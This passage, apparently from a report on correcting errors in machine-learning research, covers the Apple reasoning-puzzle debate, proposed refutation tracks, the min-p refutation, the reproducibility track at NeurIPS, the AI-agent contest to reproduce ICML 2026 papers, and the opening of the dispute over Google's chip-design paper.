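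Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. To test the argument about output limits, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing each time from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of its answers could not fully explain the failures. However, it still had to get 255 moves right in a row, so a small, steady error rate could also explain this result. When two copies of the model worked together, they did worse, often moving disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

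The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and his co-authors used only puzzles that have a solution, the model could solve them with as many as 100 pairs if the boat held four, which makes the crossing much easier. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. But it did well with a boat for two, which Apple had used for the three-pair puzzle that most of its models failed. At least some of Apple's River Crossing result therefore depended on which models Apple tested.

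Another 2025 paper, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, also counts against Lawsen's explanation. The models it tested had to write out complete Tower of Hanoi solutions in one go, and they never cut an answer short.

The best account of the collapse so far comes from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave three models about 200,000 prompts for repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They propose that a model picks up a little error from each of the many similar tokens it processes, and writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Treating each mistake as independent, as in the 99 percent example, did not fit their data well. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers, the noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions,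 the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task. With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100, 22 percent at 200 and 6 percent at 400. The noise rate never changes, but a chart would show a steep drop.

Raju and Netrapalli present this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The formula fitted most of their results well but failed completely in one case, and a good fit does not prove that the proposed mechanism is right. The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

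### What models can do on these puzzles in 2026

A language model that can run code can easily solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on language models that solved the puzzle without such a program, using twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves.

It is less clear how well a single model does when it has to write out every move itself. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine families of puzzles, still reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grows. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that Apple's results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.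 He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that Apple found a real limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models have raised it unevenly.

The scores from 2025 are poor evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning, because developers have since replaced the models tested, though later models' successes do not show that Apple mismeasured the old ones. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, which makes it hard to defend any broad claim that such models cannot reason. But finding a proof is a different task from writing out thousands of moves without a mistake. Apple's paper does not define exactly what counts as "generalizable reasoning", so both sides can still claim that the evidence supports them.

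### How far each piece travelled

*The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* both covered Apple's paper, according to Dellibarda Varela and his co-authors. The early attention went to a version that still contained the impossible puzzles. Willison (2025), who helped spread the discussion, says in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that he had "skimmed" the paper and that it struck him as a more thorough version of the trick questions people often use to catch models out.

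Lawsen's rebuttal spread just as readily, although he had checked it far less. Fudzilla's *Apple's AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) praised the rebuttal's "surgical precision". The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World at first took "C. Opus" to be someone at Anthropic, though it guessed that the name might refer to the model. Five months later, Shin's journal club discussed the rebuttal as genuine research from Anthropic. Shin posted a correction after a colleague at the company explained that it was satire. Dellibarda Varela and his co-authors, who tested the rebuttal's main argument properly, describe Lawsen as leading the defence of reasoning models and do not mention that it was satire.

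People also used the joke to avoid the criticism. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, called the rebuttal "an error-ridden joke". It did contain errors, but the boat in some of the Apple paper's river-crossing puzzles was still too small for the puzzles to be solved.

Other replies took more work. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reproduced some of Apple's results before publishing *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. He argued that a model which offers a program instead of listing 32,000 moves is showing good judgment. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), by three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, accepted that performance drops sharply but blamed Apple's experimental setup. Somebody then posted a reply to Lawsen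 titled "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reported within about a week.

A paper clearly did not need to be careful to get attention. Lawsen's paper had a funny title, a simple message and an AI co-author, and it appeared while people were still arguing. The follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and his co-authors found that each side was partly right, which is harder to put in a headline. However, the emergence paper was both popular and fairly well tested, and there is no full count of who read each paper, so we can't conclude that less careful papers generally got more attention.

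### What made these claims attractive targets

In the formula pV − K − qL, both debunkings had a large V because so many people already cared about the claims, and each counterclaim fits in one sentence. The resources required, K, were modest. Schaeffer and his co-authors could reuse published results and query a public model, and anyone can generate Tower of Hanoi puzzles for free. Junior researchers led both projects; Parshin Shojaee did the Apple work as an intern. Retaliation was probably not much of a threat, because neither paper singled out one person's work. The Apple paper did draw a mild penalty when Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that he would put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" for papers like it.

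Access also influenced which models the critics examined. Schaeffer and his co-authors chose GPT-3 partly because the public could query it. They could regrade LaMDA's answers because these were available through BIG-Bench, but for other model families they had only the published scores. Apple's team concentrated on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 because the reasoning of those models was visible, while that of OpenAI's models was not. These choices were sensible, but they mean a developer could avoid some scrutiny by releasing less.

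This has since become a bigger obstacle. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all now withhold the raw reasoning of their reasoning models. An outside critic could still count how many puzzles the latest models solve, but could not repeat Apple's analysis of where their reasoning goes wrong.

AI has made rebuttals much easier to write. Claude could draft most of Lawsen's paper, but readers still had to find its wrong assumption about how models list their moves. If critics can produce plausible rebuttals in an afternoon, everyone else will have to do more of the work of checking them.

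## Conference tracks for refutations and reproductions

Much of the argument over Apple's puzzles took place in preprints, blog posts and social media, where nobody independent had to check a rebuttal before it spread. Schaeffer and colleagues think critics end up there because machine learning conferences offer them no better venue. In a 2025 position paper, they ask the big conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing rules and as much prestige as the existing tracks. NeurIPS published the proposal in its position paper track, and a panel at the conference, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, discussed it alongside papers on AI-generated survey articles and on AI policy. In 2026 NeurIPS did open a new track, but it was for reproductions.

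### Why critics end up on social media

The largest conferences leave it to authors to correct or withdraw a flawed paper, and authors rarely withdraw one even after admitting a mistake. Better initial reviewing would help, but Schaeffer and colleagues doubt it will happen. Reviewers are either volunteers or authors whom the conference requires to review, and the main reward for doing it well is free registration. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that, in their experience, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than the few weeks reviewers have.

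Some critics say little. Keller Jordan, for example, doubted Sophia, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training), but thought the field would not value a paper about a badly tuned baseline. He tweeted about it, and anybody who missed his tweets may still accept the original comparison.

Other doubts stay scattered for years, as a co-author's doubts about the 2014 Doc2Vec paper did. Schaeffer and colleagues credit Edward Raff and Andrew Farris with piecing the story together in 2023.

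An error can also outlive its correction. In 2020, OpenAI researchers studied what happens when a model writes n answers and keeps only the one that a scoring program likes best. They measured how far this moves the model from its original behaviour with the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n

and other researchers built on it. Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit, which can be far too high. Take a model that always writes the same answer. Picking the best of four identical answers changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives about 0.64. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has gone back to see whether the earlier studies' results change.

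Even a public comment at ICLR can have little effect. Schaeffer used one to argue that a submission on model collapse had deliberately left out contrary evidence. The official handling the paper rejected it, but someone more senior overruled that decision, and the conference then selected the paper for special attention. This is Schaeffer's account, and he had published on the other side of the dispute. The proposal warns that each of its anecdotes probably has two sides.

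On social media, the size of a critic's following can matter more than the evidence, and disagreements often turn personal. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this hurts both sides. An unchecked accusation can damage someone whose work was sound, and researchers can dismiss good criticism of a bad paper because the paper passed peer review and the criticism did not.

Many of the proposal's fourteen authors had published refutations or critiques, including several that the proposal cites as examples. They know the difficulties firsthand, but they would also benefit from the track. The anecdotes show that these problems occur, but not how often.

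### What the proposed track would reward

Reviewers on the new track would judge only criticism, so they could not reject a paper just because they did not care about the work it criticised. Researchers whose work was criticised could respond, and the conference would link the criticism and the original paper so that readers of either could find the other.

Submissions would have to meet four criteria, including being rigorous, addressing something substantive such as a central claim, and being constructive rather than punitive. The substance rule would exclude papers that only complain about missing credit or small details. This is in tension with one of the proposal's own examples, in which co-author Francesco Orabona objected to an ICML 2023 prize-winner mainly because its core result was eight years old.

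The fourth criterion is significance. Reviewers would consider how influential the criticised work is and how much the criticism changes the field's understanding. Schaeffer and colleagues want the track to reward papers that overturn "widespread, deeply held important beliefs".

There is a reasonable case for this criterion, since an error in an influential paper misleads more people and reviewers' time is scarce. But Chen and colleagues found that journal critics already prefer well-known papers, and the criterion would probably strengthen that preference. The formula pV − K − qL shows how. The values below are invented, with the work K set at 4 and the expected loss from retaliation qL at 0.5.

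| | Famous target (V = 20) | Obscure target (V = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No special track | p = 0.4, total 3.5 | p = 0.2, total −3.5 |
| Track that ignores fame | p = 0.8, total 11.5 | p = 0.8, total −0.5 |
| Track that favours famous targets | p = 0.8, total 11.5 | p = 0.2, total −3.5 |

Even a track that ignored fame would widen the gap between the two targets from 7 to 12, because a better chance of success is worth more when the credit is larger. But a critic who could do the work on the obscure paper in 3 weeks instead of 4 would now gain slightly from it. With the significance criterion, the gap grows to 15 and the obscure paper is as unattractive as before.

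The criterion also rewards waiting. A paper published last month has had little time to influence anyone, so a critic who catches a mistake at once would score lower than one who lets it spread for three years. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves complain about late correction. They cite a 2021 study in which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Some of the papers were six years old, and the field had lost a lot of time before the study concluded that many of their methods were not the improvements claimed.

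Influence among researchers is also a poor guide to how many people depend on a claim. Millions of people may use a model whose system card hardly anyone cites. The proposed track would probably not cover system cards, since its stated purpose is to re-examine research published at machine learning conferences.

### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that the main tracks already publish good refutations. Agarwal's study won an award, as did the 2018 study of image-classifier defenses and the paper on emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these are just the ones that were accepted. They mention Andreas Kirsch, who submitted a reproduction to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites such work, and still had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers. One difficult review doesn't prove much. But nearly all the prize-winners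 offered a new technique or explanation as well as a refutation, so their success is weak evidence of how a paper that only shows somebody was wrong would fare.

A second worry is that the track would attract nitpicking, personal attacks or organised campaigns against well-known authors. The four criteria and the right of reply are meant to prevent this. They might stop the track from publishing a hostile paper, but they wouldn't stop anyone from posting one online, where most of the hostility already is.

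Refutations can also be wrong, as the critics of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found when they had to correct their own attack. Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict review, possibly over several rounds, with the original authors taking part. Involving the original authors seems the most useful of these ideas, because one of the defense's inventors found the error in the attack. But original authors have an interest in rejecting even sound criticism, so a conference could reasonably let them point out errors but not vote.

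### The sample refutation

To show what the track would publish, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, examined a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk that year. They chose it partly because it was prominent, with the 18th highest review score at the conference. Kirsch, whose trouble with reviewers is one of the proposal's anecdotes, co-wrote the ICLR paper.

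The paper concerned *samplers*, the rules by which a language model picks its next token. The model gives every possible token a probability. A common sampler, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then picks among them at random. The new sampler, min-p, keeps each token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a 60 percent chance and the fraction is a tenth, min-p keeps every token with at least a 6 percent chance. The inventors claimed that min-p made writing better and more varied, and that human judges had "consistently" scored it above top-p "across all settings".

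The critics found that the judges had also scored a third, plain sampler, and that the paper had left those scores out. They made up a third of the data. The paper's statistical test had pooled every setting together, which can show that min-p did better on average but not that it did so consistently. When the critics ran twelve separate comparisons, min-p was significantly better in five at the usual 5 percent threshold. Running twelve tests gives chance twelve opportunities, so they then applied a standard correction that lowers the threshold to

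0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.004

and only one comparison passed. This correction is strict. Chance alone would produce fewer than one success in twelve at the original threshold, on average, so five hints that min-p may help in some settings. It does not support "consistently".

The second problem was tuning. Trying more settings for a sampler usually raises its best score, even if the sampler is no better than others. The critics tested several samplers on a set of school mathematics problems, trying the same number of settings for each, and found min-p largely indistinguishable from the rest. The inventors objected that the test had used the wrong prompt format for most of the models. The critics reran it, and min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.

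The inventors had also claimed that 49,000 software projects used min-p, but they removed the figure after the critics challenged it. They added the missing scores to a table and ran a new study with human judges, in which min-p beat the other samplers mainly in settings where all of them produced worse text.

This took much more work than breaking an image-classifier defense. The mathematics tests alone took about 6,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost $12,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

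Schaeffer and colleagues have a strong case that the original evidence was inadequate. In places they also claim that min-p does not improve on common samplers, which is harder to establish. Finding no advantage on one set of problems with fairly small models does not rule out an advantage elsewhere.

### The Reproducibility Challenge becomes a NeurIPS track

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) is older and less combative than the proposal. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR in 2018 by inviting people to pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. It was useful training for students, and a University of Amsterdam course built its curriculum around it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, which announced the new track, acknowledges that the field's preference for novelty gives researchers little reason to do this work. The organisers have therefore gradually raised the reward.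 They published early reports in *ReScience*, a journal for reproductions, moved to the better-known TMLR in 2023, and held their own conference at Princeton in 2025.

In 2026 the Challenge became an official NeurIPS track, which NeurIPS calls the Challenge's first "dedicated home inside a major ML conference". According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors must first have their paper accepted by TMLR with at most minor revisions. The Challenge's committee then checks that the paper suits the track and decides whether it gets a talk or a poster. The paper remains a TMLR publication and does not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

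TMLR reviews papers all year, so authors can improve their work without a conference deadline, and acceptance there counts whatever the committee decides. But the credit is smaller than proposed. Miserocchi and colleagues measured how an ordinary ICLR acceptance affects a career, and nobody has shown that a NeurIPS poster without a place in the proceedings has the same effect. The audience is also smaller. NeurIPS is meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris this year, and reproducibility papers appear only in Sydney, while the 88 papers in the ordinary journal track, 64 of them also from TMLR, are spread across all three cities (NeurIPS, 2026).

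The scope is narrower as well. Reproducibility must be the central focus, so a critic who accepts every number in a paper but rejects its main assumption would have to present the critique as a test of whether the claim generalises. The target must have appeared at a top conference or journal since 2025, which excludes Doc2Vec, Sophia, the OpenAI formula and nearly every other example in the proposal. This rule encourages early correction, which the significance criterion would not. The rules do not guarantee a link from the original paper to the reproduction and give the original authors no special role.

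NeurIPS has not adopted the refutations track. Its 2026 calls include main-track papers, evaluations and datasets, position papers and reproducibility, but not refutations. NeurIPS describes the Challenge as the first home for reproducibility work at a major conference, so ICML and ICLR presumably had no reproducibility track at the time of the announcement.

### The first sixteen papers

The Challenge was due to notify authors on 7 October 2026. MLRC (2026) lists sixteen accepted papers, to be presented in Sydney on 10 December. That is few for a field whose largest conference received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025.

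The list gives titles and prizes but not the outcomes of the reproductions, and there is no official count of failures. Most titles are neutral, such as "Reproducibility study of" followed by the name of the original. A simple count might mislead anyway, because the organisers say that a paper is never just reproducible or not, and many reports confirm some claims and not others. NeurIPS has said that a careful reproduction that fails is as valuable as one that succeeds, but without the outcomes, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agree.

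The sixteen papers cover fewer than sixteen targets, because two teams reproduced the same fairness method, FACTER, and two others reproduced the same paper on interpreting a type of neural network from its weights. Repeated checks are useful, but they leave other papers unchecked. One team revisited a defense meant to prevent malicious AI editing of face photographs. No title mentions a frontier developer's safety claim.

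*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* is on the list and won one of two Outstanding Paper awards. It is the proposal's sample refutation, written to promote the proposed track, and it won this NeurIPS prize without that track, about a year and a half after it was first posted. The prize also suggests that the committee will accept an outright refutation with enough re-analysis.

*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, won the Best Paper award. They randomly selected 100 experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track and had an AI agent compare each paper's claims with its code. Only 87 had released any code. Among those, the agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Only 8 percent of papers had code that the agent could find for every result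 it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the reported discrepancies and judged 2 to be wrong and another 10 trivial.

Most of these discrepancies don't refute the paper's main claim. Typically, some code was missing or didn't follow the procedure the paper described. But a random sample shows how common such problems are, including in papers that no critic would have chosen to examine. Checking the sample was practical only because an agent did most of the reading. Other researchers have since used agents to attempt reproductions on a much larger scale.

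## The 2026 effort to reproduce ICML papers with AI agents

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, held a public contest to reproduce that year's ICML papers. Each participant picked a paper, had a *coding agent* (an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision) work on it, and published the results in an online logbook. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a post on Hugging Face's blog, that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in the 19 days from 15 July to 2 August. The logbooks cover 2,226 papers, about 35 percent of the 6,352 that ICML accepted (陈, 2026, *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*). By comparison, the NeurIPS reproducibility track accepted sixteen papers in 2026.

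This would have been impractical a year or two earlier. In April 2025, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI introduced PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate twenty ICML papers from scratch and grades them on 8,316 small tasks. The best agent scored 21.0 percent and human experts 41.4 percent, as Daniel Vaughan (2026) recounts. By August 2026, Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, could describe a fairly small model, trained specially for replication, that did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held back from its training. (It hands the programming to other coding agents, so the small model is not the whole cost.)

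### Points and prizes

The organisers divided each paper into claims, and a language model judged the logbooks. Hugging Face (2026) gave 2 points for each claim that a participant fully reproduced or fully falsified, 1 point for a "toy-scale" reproduction, such as one using a fraction of the data, and nothing for any other result. A paper with five claims was worth up to 10 points, and participants could score only once per paper.

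The prizes were small, with $2,000 in credit for renting graphics processors for first place, $1,000 for second, and $500 each for the best falsification and the best reproduction involving a human. In *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), Hugging Face also offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750 people who asked. Everyone with at least one verified logbook got a certificate. For most participants, the main reward was a place on the public leaderboard. Hugging Face promised in *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) that staff would read the top logbooks before awarding any prizes.

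The contest gave equal points for reproducing and falsifying a claim, so it avoided the bias that economics editors had shown towards replications that overturn a result. The only extra reward for finding fault was a chance at one $500 prize.

The points also did not depend on a paper's fame. Critics usually prefer famous targets because the credit, V in the expected-gain formula pV − K − qL, is larger. Here V was the same for every claim, so the work, K, mattered much more. Suppose an agent needs half an hour to check a five-claim paper that consists of algebra, and two days for one that involves training a model. Both papers are worth 10 points. Working around the clock for 19 days, the agent could finish 912 papers of the first kind or 9 of the second.

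### How the leaders reached hundreds of logbooks

The user ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, later posted about the result, and a commenter replied with a detailed analysis. The commenter had rebuilt the leaderboard from its public records and got these results for the top two.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Logbooks | 363 | 352 |
| Claims verified | 1,770 | 1,614 |
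| Claims falsified | 160 | 267 |
| Toy-scale results | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive results | 8 | 18 |
| Points | 3,863 | 3,805 |

The winner averaged one logbook every 75 minutes, day and night, while the average participant produced between five and six in the whole contest. The second-placed user lost 79 points for toy-scale and inconclusive results and the leader lost only 19, which explains the gap between them. ProCreations had falsified many more claims, but that did not affect the ranking.

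Some papers took little compute to check. Another user, Tang, has public collections that include theoretical results checked on an ordinary processor and five benchmark papers that required running existing models but not training any.

ProCreations checked one paper, about how well language models reason about relations, without running a model. The agent recalculated figures from the paper's own tables and charts in a few seconds, and *Falsification logbook* lists all six claims as falsified. One error was to describe a fall of 39.7 percentage points as a fall of 39.7 percent. Accuracy had dropped from about 66 percent to 26 percent, a fall of 60 percent, so the correction makes the effect of difficulty look larger. In another error, which seems more serious, three averages over cases of every size were presented as averages for small cases, where the ranking of the three was reversed.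 If the judge agreed with all six verdicts, the percentage error and the reversed ranking each earned 2 points.

Some participants seem to have tried for points with work that had hardly any connection to the paper. One gave a model ten mathematics problems and found that extra attempts solved none of those it had missed the first time. The participant presented this as a "proxy" for the claims of a paper on dividing a model's work between local devices and remote servers, and estimated that the resulting logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, should earn 4 points. In a second logbook, the participant used the same test and much of the same text for a different paper, and estimated 2 points. The judge may have awarded nothing for either.

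### What the contest found

Participants verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers they examined, and fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12 percent. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23 percent. Abid reports that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. If all of those papers are in the 23 percent, they make up nearly half of it. Many of the other results were inconclusive because the authors had not released something the agent needed or because the test was too small.

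Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, which would be 16 per paper examined. But the two leaders' logbooks averaged between five and six claims, so the total probably includes repeated tests of the same claim, or claims from papers that nobody attempted.

The 23 percent is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong, because participants chose which papers to test, one minor error was enough to put a paper in this group, and reviewers later showed that some of the falsifications were mistaken. Treating the papers in the 51 percent as correct would be equally risky, since a paper needed only one verified claim to count.

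Some of the errors were real and would have been hard for a conference reviewer to spot. Abid mentions a flawed theorem about robustness, as well as counterexamples that appeared only when an experiment ran longer than the original. One paper's code minimised a different quantity from the one its theory described. In another, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts the same length for processing, had distorted the scores. Some authors the organisers contacted confirmed the findings and began making corrections. That is a better response than most comments in the *American Economic Review* got, although these authors may not be typical.

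### A corollary with two verdicts

The commenter's clearest example of a conflict is Corollary 5.6 in a paper on setting learning rates (the step sizes used in training) across a network's layers. The corollary covers values of α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 on networks of sixty different widths. In every case the "balanced" point was a local maximum, but the corollary evidently needed a local minimum. The judge marked the corollary as falsified.

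A participant called AceVikings tested α at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 with three widths, and the corollary held. It appeared to fail at 0.66, but AceVikings attributed this to the calculation converging slowly. The judge marked the corollary as verified.

An invented example shows how both participants could have done their sums correctly. Suppose a paper claims that the function

f(x) = (0.65 − α)x² + x⁴

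is lowest at x = 0 for every α from 0 to 2/3. Someone who tries 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 will find that it is. But once α passes 0.65 the first term turns negative, and f dips slightly on either side of zero. With α at 0.66, the lowest points are at about x = 0.07 and x = −0.07. A computer search that stops at 0.07 looks very much like one that was heading for 0 and needed more time.

ProCreations has the better case, assuming the calculation is right, because a claim about every value in a range is false if it fails for one of them. The commenter also called the endpoint test "the better experiment". The error's importance is less clear. If the corollary fails only at exactly 2/3, the authors can fix it by changing "up to and including" to "below". If the failure at 0.66 was also real, the corollary is wrong for part of the range, and other researchers might have relied on that part.

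The judge had assessed each logbook on the evidence in it, as the organisers intended, and the commenter did not blame it. The commenter concluded that "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper". By the commenter's count, 405 claims in 240 papers had been both verified and falsified, close to Abid's figure of 242 papers. The same judge, the language model GLM-5.2, gave all of these verdicts, so differences between judges cannot explain the contradictions.

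Other participants had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified, so one person was involved in about a third of all the contradictions. Perhaps ProCreations tested claims more rigorously than others did, as with the corollary, or was quicker to call a small discrepancy a falsification. We can't tell which from the count alone. We also can't tell how often two tests of the same claim disagree without knowing how many claims were tested at least twice.

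### What happens when refutations become cheap

Agents mainly reduce K. Take the earlier example of an obscure defense whose refutation would bring a credit of only 2. Suppose an agent reduces the person's share of the work from 4 weeks to 0.1 weeks, about half a day, and publishing under a username reduces the expected loss from retaliation to 0.1. Suppose also that the agent's refutations are much less reliable, so that p is only 0.3. The total is now

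0.3 × 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4

An attempt to refute a claim is worth making even though it will probably fail to produce a correct refutation that people believe. If it took 4 weeks of work, it would not be worth making even if it were certain to succeed. When the work required (K) is this low, it makes sense to try refuting almost any claim.

The contest affected p in two opposing ways. It guaranteed that a person or a language model would assess every logbook, so nobody had to persuade a reviewer that an obscure paper was worth discussing. But p also depends on whether people believe the refutation, and readers who know that agents have produced thousands of verdicts, including hundreds that contradict each other, have less reason to trust any particular one.

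The effort improved target selection in one respect, because it covered 2,226 papers from a single conference, more than any critic motivated by ordinary academic credit would have examined. Participants could score only once per paper, so the leaders had to spread their attention over hundreds of papers, many of which probably had few other readers. About 4,100 accepted papers still received no logbook.

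### Missing code, closed models and expensive experiments

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide written for the agents, says they "must still attempt an independent reproduction" even if a paper's authors have released no code or data. Authors therefore can't avoid all scrutiny by withholding their code. However, an agent that rebuilds a method from a written description and gets a worse result may have rebuilt it badly.

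Small tests are just as ambiguous. In a Hugging Face collection on a method for matching photographs of the same place from different viewpoints, one participant wrote that an 18 percent claim "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The claim might be false, or the method might need the full amount of data.

A separate project shows how hard full-scale tests are to run. In July 2026 SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, checked all 168 ICML papers selected for talks. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that only 104 of them had released code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and only eight of these confirmed more than 80 percent of the paper's claims. Leaving out experiments that did not run, stopped early or were too big for SAI's hardware raised the median paper's score from about 30 percent to between 42 and 50 percent. A good part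 of the apparent failure was therefore due to tests that were never properly run.

SAI estimated that fully rerunning the median paper would cost about $8,900. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. The $20 credit in the Hugging Face contest would pay for about 0.2% of the median rerun. Agents save a lot of human labour, but they don't reduce the processor time an experiment needs.

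Four of the papers SAI examined relied on models that their developers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the original experiments. Hugging Face's rules let participants replace a closed model with a comparable open one, provided that the original model was not itself the paper's contribution. Substitution is reasonable for a paper that proposes a general prompting method for language models, but it would not work for a frontier developer's safety claim, which concerns how one particular model behaves.

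Agents can also find discrepancies without rerunning everything. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but SAI found that the released version had trained 6.31 percent. Checks like this take little effort, but they depend on what the authors have released.

### Too few people to settle disagreements

The more claims agents check, the more reported errors experts have to assess. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 percent of 10,000 claims are false, and that agents catch 80 percent of the false ones but wrongly reject 5 percent of the true ones. They would report 400 real errors and 475 false alarms. If an expert needed two hours to assess each report, assessing them all would take 1,750 hours, or about a year of full-time work. At the same rate, the contest's 405 contradictions would take one person about twenty weeks.

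A language model can do some of this. Hughes reports that the automatic judge used to train the replication agent agrees with people about a replication's quality. But assessing a single replication is easier than deciding which of two competent ones is right, and GLM-5.2 was not used to compare logbooks. Abid thinks people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret what happens in long experiments and assess results that numbers do not capture. People also have to decide which errors matter, since the leaderboard treated a misplaced percent sign the same as a broken theorem.

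Organisers can at least make the experts' job quicker. When Iversen and colleagues audited NeurIPS papers, they had the system try to disprove its own findings before showing them to anyone. Each finding cited specific places in the paper and the code, and about half came with a short program that tested the problem. These measures probably help explain why so few of the findings that people checked were wrong. Confirming that code is missing is also easier than deciding whether a theorem fails.

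The contest gave participants little reason to do this work. A participant who spent a whole day finding out which verdict on Corollary 5.6 was correct could have earned at most 2 points. In the same day, a participant working at the leader's pace would have produced nineteen new logbooks.

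## The dispute over Google's chip-design paper

Researchers have been arguing for over five years about a June 2021 *Nature* paper in which Google described using AI to lay out computer chips. By comparison, coding agents tested claims from more than 2,000 ICML papers in 19 days. Google has never released the chip designs behind the *Nature* paper's main results. A group of employees with access to Google's designs concluded that older methods worked better, but the company refused to let them publish and fired the manager who led them.

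### What the *Nature* paper claimed

A block of a chip contains large components called *macros*, which are mostly memory, and often millions of tiny *standard cells*, all connected by wires. Designers have to choose where the macros go. A poor choice makes the wires longer, wastes power and delays signals. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) described a program that uses reinforcement learning to learn where to place macros from the scores of many trial layouts.

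The program, which Google later named AlphaChip, puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler method then adds the standard cells in clusters, and the program receives a score:

score = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion and density measure how crowded the wires and components are, and λ and γ are their weights in the score. The score is only a *proxy* for what designers want. To find a layout's real timing and power use, they have to run commercial design software, which can take up to 72 hours.

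Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that in under six hours their method, AlphaChip, produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The six hours did not include *pre-training*, 48 hours of earlier training on 20 other chip blocks. The main results cover five blocks of Google's TPU, a chip for running AI models, and fit "comparable" better than "superior". AlphaChip beat the human designers on all five blocks when judged by the most delayed signal, but on only two when judged by the combined delay of all late signals. It beat them on three blocks for power and three for wirelength.

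The paper also reported beating two automatic methods, RePlAce and *simulated annealing*. RePlAce is a program from the University of California, San Diego. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that help, but sometimes accepts a harmful change to avoid getting stuck.

### The rebuttal inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google manager with a doctorate in chip-design software, was responsible for judging whether the method had commercial potential. Chatterjee (2023), in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, gives only his side of the events, though under penalty of perjury. In the summer of 2020, his team reported internally that commercial tools were competitive with AlphaChip. In October, he told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division and a co-author of the paper, that simulated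 annealing seemed to beat AlphaChip reliably. The paper was submitted to *Nature* on 3 November.

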